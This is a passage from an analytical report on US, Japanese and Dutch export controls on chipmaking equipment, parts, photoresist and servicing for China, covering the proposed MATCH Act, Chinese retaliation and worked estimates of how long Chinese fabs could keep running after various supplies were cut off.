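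Japanese trade statistics can't show how much of the content of Chinese etching and deposition tools comes from Japan. They have a category for parts made specifically for chip equipment, but ordinary valves, pumps, power supplies and seals fall into other categories, along with goods for chemical plants and hospitals. The totals for finished machines cover the tools China buys, rather than the parts inside the tools it makes. China bought equipment worth $14.3 billion from Japan in 2024. In the year to March 2026, sales to China by five big Japanese toolmakers fell by more than 10%, and by almost 20% at the three that make machines for patterning and processing wafers.

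That decline shows that Chinese fabs are buying fewer Japanese machines, but some of the Chinese replacements need Japanese parts. If a fab buys 100 Chinese etchers instead of 100 Japanese ones at $5 million each, Japan loses $500 million in sales. If each Chinese etcher contains $300,000 worth of Japanese parts, Japan recovers $30 million in parts sales. Japan's total exports then fall by $470 million, even though Chinese toolmakers need more Japanese valves and flow controllers.

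## Working out which supplies could be cut off, and by whom

Japanese parts can reach Chinese toolmakers fairly freely because Japan's export rules for chipmaking deal mainly with finished machines. American rules also cover parts, materials and repair work when the buyer is an advanced fab or a blacklisted company. A government that has the power to stop a supply may still decide that the lost sales and Chinese retaliation would do too much harm.

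### What the three governments already restrict

The main American controls, introduced by the Commerce Department in October 2022, require a licence for any American item, however simple, that would help a Chinese fab make advanced chips. For processors, "advanced" means the 16 and 14 nm generations and everything finer. Chinese toolmakers also could no longer buy many American parts without a licence. In December 2024 the department extended the controls to 24 more types of tool and added 140 organisations, including Naura and Piotech, to its Entity List, a blacklist of buyers who need a licence to receive American goods.

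Japan followed on 23 July 2023 by requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment: eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for annealing (heating the wafer) and inspection. The rule gives 42 friendly countries and territories easier terms and requires an individual licence for shipments anywhere else, including China, which it doesn't name. Japan's economy ministry, METI, has since added to the list, for instance electron microscopes that can image a chip's circuits.

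The Netherlands let ASML's licence to ship an EUV scanner to China expire in 2019, after American lobbying. In September 2023 it began to require licences for immersion scanners from the NXT:2000i upwards and for some deposition tools. A year later it added the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which until then had needed an American licence if they were going to an advanced fab. It extended the requirement to some measuring and inspection tools in April 2025.

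In the table, "licence" means the exporter must apply for one. American officials usually refuse applications for advanced fabs, while Dutch and Japanese officials decide case by case. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands has a public list of Chinese fabs barred from buying chipmaking equipment, so only the American rules need two columns.

| Supply | US: anywhere in China | US: listed firms and advanced fabs | Japan: any Chinese buyer | Netherlands: any Chinese buyer |
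|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | Licence for listed advanced tools | Licence for everything American | Licence for the 23 types and later additions | Licence for EUV and current immersion scanners, some deposition and inspection tools |
| Components | Licence for many parts that Chinese toolmakers would build into equipment | Licence for everything American | Licence for a few specialised parts; most valves, pumps and power supplies are free | Licence for some parts of listed machines |
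| Materials | Few restrictions | Licence for everything American | Licence for EUV resist; ArF and KrF resist apparently free | Few restrictions |
| Servicing | No general ban | Americans need a licence | No general ban; licence for technology belonging to listed machines | No general ban; licence for some software and technology |

The Japanese list leaves out immersion tracks and ArF photoresist, two of the supplies that China would find hardest to replace. The 2023 list covers coater-developers only for EUV resist, so Tokyo Electron can sell China immersion tracks, for which it has hardly any competition. Japan's photoresist entry follows an international agreement that covers resists for wavelengths shorter than 193 nm, which includes EUV resist but excludes ArF resist, used at exactly 193 nm. Yam News claims that Japan began requiring export licences for ArF resist in November 2025,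 which would close that gap, but the claim is unconfirmed.

METI could close both gaps without a new law. It announced the 23 types on 31 March 2023 and was enforcing the rule 114 days later. It can also tell a single exporter that an unlisted product needs a licence because of a risk of military use, and it doesn't have to publish such notices. METI could easily use them to slow resist deliveries without announcing it, though there is no evidence that it has.

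The difference between country-wide and named-buyer rules matters most for scanners. A toolmaker that sells an NXT:1980i to a fab for 28 nm chips can't be sure where the machine will be in three years, and SMIC has shown that such scanners can also print 7 nm chips. A country-wide ban removes that uncertainty, but the toolmaker also loses every customer in the country that would use the scanners only for less advanced chips, such as those in washing machines.

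### How American law reaches a foreign machine

The United States can restrict machines that never touch American soil. Under its foreign direct product rule, it claims jurisdiction over foreign goods made with American technology, software or equipment. A second rule concerns American parts inside foreign goods. It normally applies only if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of the product's value. If a $60 million scanner contains $6 million of such parts, the share is

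$6 million / $60 million = 10%

and the scanner is outside the rule. Washington has lowered the threshold to zero for some chipmaking tools, and one controlled part is then enough to bring the whole machine under American law.

American officials used the direct product rule in 2020 to stop TSMC making chips for Huawei. In December 2024 they wrote a version for chipmaking equipment, but exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and some thirty other countries. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains the exemption as part of an American habit of adopting stricter controls first and giving the Dutch and Japanese time to catch up, though Congress now thinks they have had enough time.

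A company that ignores the rule risks fines, seizure of assets and the loss of American technology, according to ChinaTalk. Seagate, an American hard drive maker, agreed in 2023 to pay a $300 million fine for selling foreign-made drives to Huawei. For ASML, losing American technology is a greater threat than a fine, because the lasers in its immersion scanners come from San Diego.

Washington would probably never cut ASML off completely, since American chipmakers can't buy EUV scanners from anyone else. But it could let Cymer ship lasers only for scanners that stay out of China. That threat is believable because it wouldn't hurt American chipmakers. Tokyo Electron doesn't depend on any single American part as much as ASML depends on Cymer's lasers, so American officials would have to rely on the general claim that its machines contain chips made with American technology.

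### What the MATCH Act would add

The MATCH Act would turn this power into an obligation. The House version, H.R. 8170 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, 2026), was introduced in April 2026. Four senators introduced the Senate version (U.S. Senate, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, 2026) eleven days later.

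Both bills contain a country-wide ban and a ban on sales to particular buyers. The country-wide ban would cover all immersion scanners, whatever their overlay accuracy, including the NXT:1980i that Chinese fabs can still order. It would also cover tools that make through-silicon vias, the vertical connections in the stacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that AI chips need. Tom's Hardware reports that lawmakers have since dropped a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep holes in very cold wafers. Existing foreign-owned fabs in China, such as Samsung's in Xi'an, would be exempt.

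The ban on particular buyers is less well known but could hurt Chinese toolmakers more. It would apply to advanced fabs, to all facilities of SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC, and to every Chinese producer of chipmaking equipment. A Japanese company could no longer sell AMEC a flow controller for its etchers, because the controller contains chips and the bills presume that any chip inside a foreign product depends on American technology.

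Rubber seals and photoresist contain no chips. To claim jurisdiction over Japanese photoresist, American officials would have to show that it contains controlled American ingredients, or that the plant or its main equipment came from American technology. The MATCH Act is therefore strong on machines and electronic parts but weak on materials, and Japan would keep most of the control over materials.

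Both bills define servicing broadly enough to include remote diagnosis, software updates, calibration, training and even passing on maintenance advice. An ASML engineer in Veldhoven would need a licence to answer a phone call from an SMIC fab, and officials would have to refuse the licence.

After enactment, officials would have 60 days to list the machines and facilities covered. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching rules, and the administration could extend this once by up to 90 days if an ally was taking concrete steps. If the president signed the act on 31 December 2026, the deadline would fall on 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the extension. Chinese fabs could spend those five to eight months stocking up. Under the bills, officials who want the extension must explain what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

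The bills, as introduced, differ in how much freedom they leave the administration.

| Point | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Companies named as a concern | 15, including AMEC, Naura, SMEE and Kingsemi | 5: CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC |
| When the US restricts an ally's exports | Unless officials certify that all allies have matched the controls | After officials certify that diplomacy has failed and that delay would harm national security |
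| When a Chinese tool counts as an adequate substitute | China makes it "in high volume" and as well as the market leader does | China makes enough for 75% of demand from the countries concerned, and foreign advanced chipmakers would be as happy to buy it |
| Expiry | After five years | None |

ChinaTalk says the House and Senate bills differ mainly in tone, and the Senate bill does describe a diplomatic agreement, with positive incentives, as the best path. But the Senate bill's extra certification could matter in practice, because an administration that wanted to protect a trade deal with Beijing could say that talks were still making progress. Both bills accept allied controls with "the same practical effect", which leaves room for a compromise with the Dutch government.

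The 75% test gives an idea of which tools would escape. Chinese companies have 35% of the world market for machines that strip resist with plasma. If China buys 39% of the world's output, as assumed earlier for tracks, they make enough to supply

35% / 39% ≈ 90%

of its demand. They would pass on volume, though much of that share comes from US-based Mattson. For dry etchers the figure is 28%, well short of the threshold. Both bills also judge Chinese production as it stood on the day of enactment, so a later Chinese success wouldn't automatically free a tool from the ban.

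The House bill's controls would last five years, so if they were enacted at the end of 2026, they would lapse at the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project's median date for commercial 7 nm production on Chinese scanners is 2035. If that forecast is right, Congress would have to renew the act to keep the ban in place while China still needed ASML.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

Congress has been trying to pass the MATCH Act as part of the annual defence bill, which it rarely fails to pass. On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise between the version the House passed on 22 July and the one the committee approved in June. In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report that the House could vote on the compromise that week and that the chip measures gained momentum from a scandal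 over Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company.

The MATCH Act is one of three chip bills in the package, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish digest of reports by the South China Morning Post and others. Early press accounts described the package's purpose more than its exact wording, so the final terms may differ from both April bills.

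A delay remained possible. On the morning of 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had said the proposal was too broad and might have to wait until 2027. The negotiated text came out later that day, which makes a delay less likely. If the measure were delayed, its sponsors would have to start again, because unfinished bills expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. They would have a good chance, since the measure has support in both parties.

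### Which government could stop what

The next table brings together the legal powers and the suppliers traced in earlier sections.

| Supply | Who could stop it | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| New immersion scanners | Netherlands; US through lasers and other modules | Refusing licences under existing Dutch rules, or the MATCH Act |
| Lasers for Chinese scanners | US and Japan together | American control of Cymer plus a Japanese rule for Gigaphoton |
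| Immersion tracks | Japan; US with difficulty | A longer METI list, or the MATCH Act |
| ArF resist | Japan | A longer METI list, or notices to individual makers |
| Parts for Chinese etchers and deposition tools | US, Japan and several European countries | The MATCH Act for parts with chips in them; national rules for the rest |
| Servicing of installed scanners | Netherlands and Japan; US through its own citizens and parts | New national rules, or the MATCH Act |

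Japan could cut off tracks and photoresist on its own. The Netherlands could do the same with scanners, because Nikon, the other supplier, would need years to expand. No government could cut off ordinary parts by itself. A toolmaker that lost Japanese valves could buy from Swagelok in the United States, if it could get a licence, or from Swiss, Korean or Chinese makers.

### The money at stake

The five largest toolmakers' $38 billion in sales to China in 2024 was probably a peak, because fabs were buying ahead of tighter controls. China's share of KLA's revenue fell from about 43% in KLA's 2024 financial year to 33% in the next, and its share of ASML's fell from 36% in 2024 to about a fifth (IO+'s figure). Sales by the five big Japanese toolmakers fell by more than a tenth in the year to March 2026.

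The MATCH Act would cut off only part of what remains, though analysts disagree on how much. The investment research firm Morningstar says the act threatens €5–7 billion of ASML's sales, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). That is 15–21% of the company's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, or roughly everything it sells in China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the threatened sales at up to $9 billion.

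These are sales at risk, which is different from the money that ASML would actually lose. Morningstar thinks that ASML could sell most of the machines to other customers because demand is so strong. If ASML lost €6 billion of Chinese orders and found other buyers for 80% of them, its loss would be

€6 billion × (1 − 0.80) = €1.2 billion

or less than 4% of its 2025 revenue. That reasoning holds only while chipmakers are queuing for scanners. A fall in AI investment would make Chinese orders valuable again. ASML also can't redirect service revenue, because the machines are already in China. If a fifth of the €2.8 billion that ASML earned from service and upgrades in the second quarter of 2026 came from China, the business is worth

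€2.8 billion × 4 × 20% ≈ €2.2 billion a year

The sales Japan would lose depend heavily on what it withholds. China imported $14.3 billion of Japanese chipmaking equipment in 2024 but bought only $771 million of photoresist from all countries. If Japanese companies supplied 80% of the resist, they earned about $620 million from it, so a complete ban on equipment would cost Japan about 23 times as much in sales as a complete ban on resist. A resist ban would also affect the fabs much sooner. Resist is the better choice if Japan considers only lost sales, but China would probably retaliate according to the damage it suffered.

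### The arguments for and against the bill

The sponsors argue for the act by pointing to gaps between American and allied rules. In the statement that Senate Democrats published, Senator James Risch says the act would close loopholes that adversaries use to obtain chipmaking equipment. In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, published by the Office of Rep. Baumgartner, co-sponsor Maggie Goodlander says she also wants a level playing field with allies. Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, also urge Washington to rally its partners.

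Tokyo Electron can sometimes sell a tool to an advanced Chinese fab when Applied Materials can't, and blacklisted toolmakers can replace many American parts with European or Japanese ones. In such cases the American rule costs American companies money without slowing China much, which gives the sponsors a commercial motive as well as a security one. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, pointed to the commercial motive in 2024, when he said the restrictions were becoming harder to defend as a matter of national security.

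The Dutch government objects mainly to the US deciding what ASML may export. It considers the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely ill-advised and, furthermore, unnecessary" because rules and agreements already exist. The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

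Jetten is right that rules exist, but they only keep the best scanners out of China and good ones out of its advanced fabs. They don't stop China from building up a large fleet of NXT:1980i machines. Whether the bill is unnecessary depends on whether that fleet is a danger, which is a separate question from sovereignty. Critics such as @lithos_graphein do address that question, predicting that a total ban would give Chinese fabs a reason to help Aishengna.

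In earlier talks, Japan worried about retaliation. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened severe economic measures if Japan further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota privately told the Japanese government that it feared losing access to minerals for its cars. Tokyo Electron also had reason to object, since it earned more than 40% of its revenue in China in the year to March 2024.

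The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, intends to ask Washington not to enforce the act if it passes (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). Stan also notes that the Netherlands criticised American restrictions in 2023 and introduced its own the same year. The Netherlands will probably do something similar again. A Dutch rule that stopped exports of new immersion scanners but allowed some repairs at mature fabs would let the government say it had decided for itself, and a sympathetic US administration could accept the rule as having the same practical effect as the act.

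### Japan's 2019 controls on South Korea

Japan has restricted chip materials before, in a dispute with South Korea over compensation for wartime forced labour. On 1 July 2019 METI announced that, from 4 July, exporters would need a separate licence for each contract to supply South Korea with three materials: hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers; fluorinated polyimide, a film for displays; and certain photoresists, mainly for EUV. METI could act this quickly because all three were already on its control list, so it only had to withdraw the general permits that had let exporters ship to South Korea without applying each time. Licence reviews could take up to 90 days.

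South Korean fabs kept running despite Japan's restrictions. Samsung obtained EUV resist from a plant in Belgium that JSR partly owned, and METI approved its first shipment of resist in August. The hydrogen fluoride trade suffered far more, with South Korea's imports from Japan falling from about $67 million in 2018 to under $10 million in 2020, partly because Korean makers such as Soulbrain increased production. Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023, but by then its exporters had lost much of the business.

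Japan gave South Korea, a friendly country, three days' notice before restricting materials, in a dispute that began over history rather than security. Chinese fabs could face similar restrictions with as little warning. They might not be able to buy resist through Belgium, as South Korean firms did, if European governments cooperated with Japan. Resist is also harder to replace than hydrogen fluoride, a single compound that a new supplier can match by purifying it well enough.

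But METI can't repeat the three-day move with ArF resist unless that resist is already on its list. South Korea also had little to retaliate with. Its consumers boycotted Japanese beer and cars, which hurt the brewers but didn't threaten Japanese industry as a whole. The 2019 case is therefore better evidence of Japan's legal power than of its willingness to use that power against China. Japan had a similar opportunity in its dispute with Beijing that began in November 2025, but there is no good evidence that it stopped resist shipments.

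### How China could retaliate

China tends to answer chip controls with controls on minerals. It began requiring licences for gallium and germanium exports on 1 August 2023, nine days after Japan's equipment list took effect. In December 2024 it banned sales of both metals to the United States, the day after Washington issued new chip controls. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the MATCH Act and its companion bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

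Rare earths give China more leverage than gallium. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven of them, including yttrium. Toolmakers coat the inside of etching chambers with yttrium oxide because it resists plasma, and they use rare-earth magnets in precision motors. A Chinese restriction could slow production of the machines that foreign governments were refusing to let China buy.

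In October 2025 Beijing went further and announced that foreign goods containing as little as 0.1% of Chinese rare earths by value would require licences, its own version of the American rules on foreign products. Three weeks later, the two governments agreed on a truce. China suspended the new rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its Entity List to companies at least half-owned by listed ones. An American administration had suspended an export control under Chinese pressure, which helps explain why Congress wants to give officials less discretion.

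At the end of September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in China, and European carmakers began to run short of simple chips that cost a few cents. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

Japan has come under the most pressure since. In January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to Japanese military users. In February it put 20 Japanese entities on its export control list and another 20 on a watch list. Chinese rare-earth shipments to Japan had also stalled in 2010, during a dispute over islands in the East China Sea. Japan then spent more than a decade financing mines and processing elsewhere, but China's share of its rare-earth imports has only fallen from about 90% to around 60%.

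Japan therefore looks unlikely to ban photoresist exports to China outside a military crisis, unless the United States and Europe can help replace the minerals Japan would lose. A ban on exports of new immersion tracks is more plausible, since it would not disrupt existing Chinese production. US pressure could lead to such a ban even if the Japanese government would rather not act.

### What the duty on dichlorosilane implies

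Within days of the dual-use ban in January 2026, Beijing opened its anti-dumping case on Japanese dichlorosilane. Fabs use this gas to deposit films of silicon and silicon nitride. Since September, importers have had to pay deposits of up to 99.2%, so a $10,000 cylinder can cost

$10,000 × (1 + 0.992) = $19,920

before other taxes. Customs authorities return the deposit if the final ruling finds no dumping.

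Beijing must at least believe that Chinese producers can cover much of the demand for dichlorosilane in time, because a government worried about its supply of a chemical would not normally impose a duty that doubles the price. Chinese companies also make dichlorosilane, and since it is a single compound, a fab can judge a new supplier largely by purity. The duty helps these companies by giving fabs a reason to test their gas.

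But the duty is weaker evidence than it looks, because a fab that needs the Japanese gas for a critical film can still buy it. If the fab uses $2 worth on a wafer that sells for $3,000, doubling the price of the gas adds less than 0.1% of the wafer's selling price to its cost. So Beijing could impose the duty without being confident that Chinese gas was good enough for the most advanced chips.

The duty, which also affects the resist maker Shin-Etsu, is better evidence of how Beijing judges Japan. Chinese officials probably thought a resist embargo was unlikely, either because Japan would lose sales or because of China's control over rare earths. They also put the duty on a chemical that Chinese companies already make. A similar duty on Japanese immersion resist would be much better evidence that China could manage without that resist, but there was no sign of one by early December 2026.

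## Estimating how long Chinese fabs could run after a cut-off

If foreign governments banned a supply tomorrow, Chinese fabs would keep making chips for a while. How long depends on what they have in store, how fast they use it, and how much they can get elsewhere:

months until a shortage = usable stock / (monthly use − monthly supply from other sources)

Suppose a fab has 800 spare rings for its etching chambers and uses 100 a month. It can last eight months. If a Chinese company supplies 60 a month, it can last

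800 / (100 − 60) = 20 months

and if the company supplies 100, the fab never runs out. Only usable stock counts, which excludes expired resist and parts that fit a different model. There are no good public figures for the stocks, part lifetimes or breakdown rates of Chinese fabs, so the estimates below rest on stated assumptions. The order in which supplies would run short is more certain than the dates.

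### Counting the scanners

The most detailed count of immersion scanners in China comes from the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a group that favours stricter export controls. *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) first reported the count. According to WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026), CTS estimates that ASML delivered 343 scanners to China between 2012 and early 2026. Of these, 270 are the NXT:1980i, 22 are the more advanced NXT:2050i, six are another recent model, and about 45 are the NXT:1970i or older.

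This is a running total of imports, as Huxiu's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026) points out, so it doesn't show how many scanners still work. @lithos_graphein puts the number in operation at about 350, while IO+ says more than 300. Scanners delivered during 2026 may explain why @lithos_graphein's figure is higher than the CTS total.

Other sources support the count. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, says that ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners worldwide in 2024 and that 70% of its sales of them went to China:

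129 × 70% ≈ 90

CTS also counts 90 for that year, though it may have used the same ASML data. AI Futures Project says China imported about 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024, by which it apparently means immersion scanners. Those and the 89 that CTS counts for 2025 leave roughly 70 for the years before 2021, which is believable.

The total number of ASML machines in China is much larger. ASML shipped 245 dry scanners and steppers in 2024, and the House Select Committee on the CCP found that most went to China, so Chinese fabs received more than 120 dry machines that year alone. ASML had said it aimed to be able to build 600 DUV machines a year for the whole world, and a mistranslation led to the circulated figure of 600 in China, according to a correction in Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023).

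Some of the immersion scanners may not have been installed yet. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM told investors that Chinese chipmakers were struggling to "digest" the machines and spare parts they had bought, and CSIS concluded that many tools were probably waiting for installation. Gerke reports in *China hortet ASML-Technik* that the stockpile should be enough for several years of expansion. But the MATCH Act's definition of servicing includes installation, so a fab that wanted ASML's help installing a scanner would have to get it before the ban.

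### What servicing a scanner involves

An immersion scanner needs specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often carries out on site, according to the American Enterprise Institute. ASML's finance chief confirmed in July 2024 that it had employees working in Chinese customers' fabs, TrendForce reports. ASML has around 10,000 customer support staff worldwide, and China accounts for about 20% of its sales, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). If China has the same share of support staff, about 2,000 of them look after machines in China.

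The laser wears out fastest, because its pulses erode the electrodes in its two chambers and gradually damage its optics. Engineers replace the worn parts as complete modules. Other parts, such as stage motors, sensors and the nozzles that handle the water, last longer but can fail with little warning.

After replacing a module, engineers have to recalibrate the machine. A new position sensor may work perfectly and still read 3 nm differently from the old one, more than the NXT:1980i's overlay of 2.5 nm. Calibration also corrects the slow drift of the lens and stages. For difficult faults, ASML's specialists examine the scanner's data remotely and tell the engineers on site what to check.

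According to Huxiu, Chinese fabs can do routine maintenance but depend heavily on ASML to calibrate the main modules, find complicated faults, and repair or replace components.

| Job | Who does it now | Likely effect if ASML left |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning, gas refills and daily checks | Mostly the fabs | Small |
| Replacing laser chambers and optics | Mostly ASML and its laser company, Cymer | None until spares run out |
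| Calibrating the lens, stages and sensors | Mostly ASML | Overlay slowly gets worse |
| Finding complicated faults | ASML, partly by remote diagnosis | Longer stoppages |
| Repairing broken modules | ASML and its suppliers | Fabs take parts from other machines |
| Updating software | ASML | Old versions keep running, but without fixes |

Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, says that other technicians would soon take over the repairs. Huxiu suggests that Nikon, Canon and Chinese toolmakers all have some ability to do this. The Japanese companies are unlikely to, since they don't know ASML's software and would need their government to tolerate it. Chinese companies could instead hire the Chinese engineers who now service these scanners for ASML. Those engineers would have experience with the machines, but they would no longer have ASML's diagnostic software, its specialists in the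 Netherlands or its supply of parts.

Money would not be much of an obstacle. IO+ gives $1–1.5 billion as the usual estimate of ASML's yearly service revenue in China. If all of it came from the 343 immersion scanners, each would cost at most

$1.5 billion / 343 ≈ $4.4 million a year

to maintain. By CTS's estimate, fabs paid about €65 million for each new one in 2024 and 2025, so they could pay several times ASML's price for repairs and still spend far less than the scanner cost.

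### If resist stopped

Immersion resist would probably run out first, because its shelf life limits a fab's stock to between two and eleven months of use. A fab can sustain full production only until one of its resists runs out, which would be after three months if it had three months' supply of one resist and eight months' supply of the others.

Rationing resist would help little, because resist expires. For example, if resist keeps for five months after delivery and a fab has four months' supply when deliveries stop, it can run at full speed for four months. Halving production would stretch the supply to eight months, but even the newest bottles expire after five, so the fab would gain only one month and throw away more than a third of its resist. It would do better to keep running at full speed and use the resist for its most valuable chips, such as AI processors.

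Finished chips would keep coming for some time after the resist ran out. If a chip needs 60 masks and the fab takes a day and a half for each, a wafer spends 90 days in production. If the last immersion layer is the 40th, wafers that have just passed it still need

(60 − 40) × 1.5 days = 30 days

and the fab can finish them as long as it has resist for the coarser layers. Output of the affected chips would then fall steeply, unless the fab had qualified a Korean or Chinese resist in the meantime.

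### If spare parts for etching and deposition stopped

Silicon rings and rubber seals in an etching chamber wear out within weeks or months, so these would be the first spare parts to run short. They are also among the easier parts for Chinese companies to make. A Chinese ring that wears out sooner would not cost the fab much machine time. Suppose a Japanese ring lasts 60 days, a Chinese one lasts 40, and the chamber is out of use for a day whenever the fab changes a ring. The time lost rises from

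1 / 61 ≈ 1.6% to 1 / 41 ≈ 2.4%

The greater danger is that a poor ring sheds particles or changes the etching near the wafer's edge, which would lower the yield.

Power supplies, valves and pumps last for years and fail a few at a time. If a fab has 500 etching chambers and 5% of their power supplies fail each year, it needs 25 replacements a year. With 25 in stock, it has no shortage in the first year. After that it loses 25 chambers a year, or 5% of its capacity, until it finds a substitute. Hengyunchang and Naura already make a few replacement parts for imported machines, so fabs would have some substitutes from the start.

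A parts embargo would probably affect Chinese toolmakers sooner than fabs, because a fab needs a new valve only when one breaks, while a toolmaker needs a full set for every machine it builds. Fabs and toolmakers would also compete for the same Chinese-made parts, so officials might have to choose between repairing old production lines and equipping new ones.

### If scanner servicing stopped

Take a fab with 40 immersion scanners that loses all help and parts from ASML. Assume that each scanner uses up one set of laser chambers a year, that the sets in use are on average half worn, and that the fab has 30 new sets in store. If it shares them out well, its lasers can run for

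(30 + 40 × 0.5) / 40 = 1.25 years

or 15 months. Unlike resist, laser chambers last longer if the fab uses them less, so running only half the scanners would stretch this to 30 months. So would refurbishing. If a Chinese company could restore half of the worn sets to new condition, the fab would get 20 a year back:

(30 + 40 × 0.5) / (40 − 20) = 2.5 years

The limit would disappear if the company could restore every set. Refurbishing a chamber means replacing electrodes, seals and bearings, which is probably much easier than building a new immersion laser. The fab could also install complete lasers from Gigaphoton if Japan allowed the sale.

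Random breakdowns need a separate calculation. Assume that each scanner contains five other modules that nobody in China can repair, and that each module has a 4% chance of failing in a given year. If one failure stops a scanner for good, the share still running after a year is

0.96⁵ ≈ 82%

The fab would have about 33 working scanners after one year, 27 after two and 22 after three.

Cannibalising, or taking parts from one machine to repair another, slows this decline. A scanner with a broken sensor still has four good modules, which can repair four others. If such transplants always worked, the fab would lose only about as many scanners as it lost modules of any one type:

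40 × 0.96³ ≈ 35

scanners would still be running after three years, instead of 22.

Now let the fab also buy ten second-hand scanners of the same model and use them only for parts. Its 40 working machines lose an average of 1.6 modules of each type a year, so the ten donors would cover

10 / 1.6 ≈ 6 years

If only half the transplanted parts worked, they would still cover about three. Swapping parts suits the Chinese fleet because nearly four-fifths of its scanners are the same model. But stripping scanners for parts would do little for the lasers, since ten half-worn sets of chambers would keep 40 scanners running for only another six or seven weeks.

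Buying old scanners to strip for parts may not be too hard. An ASML manager told DHL that almost every machine the company had ever built was still working, so there are many old ones to buy. The builders of the Shenzhen EUV prototype have already obtained ASML parts second-hand. Chinese fabs that make less advanced chips could also sell their scanners to SMIC, or officials could order them to.

A scanner can also keep running and still produce fewer good chips. If longer stoppages cost the fab a tenth of its scanner time, and worse overlay ruins a tenth of the chips that used to be good, output falls to

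0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

Losing overlay accuracy would hurt 7 nm chips first because multiple patterning depends on it. The fab could move its least accurate scanners to coarser layers, but that would leave fewer scanners for the critical layers.

The table combines these estimates. The times run from the day of the ban and apply if only that supply stops, and stops completely, while the others continue.

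| Supply cut off | First losses | Serious losses | What could delay them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion resist | After 2–11 months, about a month later for finished chips | Almost immediately after the first | Approval of Korean or Chinese resist |
| Etching and deposition parts | After about 6–12 months | After 1–3 years, for parts without an approved substitute | Chinese parts, donor machines |
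| Scanner servicing | After about 6 months, as accuracy falls and stoppages get longer | After 1–3 years, probably starting with lasers | Refurbished laser chambers, donor scanners, former ASML engineers |

Fabs would have more time to stockpile if governments announced a ban months in advance, as the MATCH Act would. They could buy laser chambers and power supplies, which store well, but couldn't build up much more photoresist.

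### Fabs that have already lost support

Some Chinese fabs have already lost their American engineers. In October 2018 the United States put Fujian Jinhua, a new memory chip maker, on its Entity List. American toolmakers withdrew their staff while the company was still preparing for volume production, and the project stopped within months.

The US rules of October 2022 reached much further. Until then, according to CSIS, toolmakers could help advanced Chinese fabs plan their buildings, install and repair machines, and solve production problems, and they sometimes developed manufacturing processes for them. According to Tom's Hardware's *The US wants ASML to stop servicing its advanced chipmaking tools*, the new licence requirement covered green card holders as well as US citizens. American toolmakers pulled their engineers out of the memory maker YMTC within days.

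YMTC kept producing and has since brought out more advanced memory chips. CSIS says that American controls set back this part of China's industry, but perhaps only temporarily. YMTC had prepared far better than Jinhua. It had been working to remove American technology from its supply chain since 2019, with more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers assigned full-time. It was also already running a fab, whereas Jinhua needed engineers to get one started. A sudden loss of support therefore seems most dangerous for a new production line.

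SMIC has also made progress since 2022, as its newest process, used for the Kirin 9030 chip, shows. So fabs can run American etching, deposition and measuring machines for at least four years without full support from the manufacturers. But they could still buy many parts from Europe and Japan during that time, and some American parts probably reached them through other countries.

However, none of these fabs has gone without ASML's support. In October 2022 ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers, but colleagues of other nationalities could continue. In August 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government would let ASML's licences to repair its best immersion scanners in China expire at the end of the year (van Gerven (2024), in *ASML faces more restrictions in China*). Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China*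 warned that SMIC might lose the ability to make 7 nm chips within a year. SMIC did not lose it, but this is little evidence against the forecast, because the Netherlands never introduced a general ban on servicing.

### The dispute over ending service

The American Enterprise Institute argues that the fleet could run indefinitely if servicing continues, and undermine every other restriction on sales. It wants to end service for any scanner capable of advanced multiple patterning, whoever owns it. CTS would cut off spare parts and maintenance only for advanced fabs.

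The narrower ban would be easier to evade. Suppose 60 of China's 343 immersion scanners are in advanced fabs, and each needs a set of laser chambers a year. The other fabs could supply them by ordering

60 / 283 ≈ 21%

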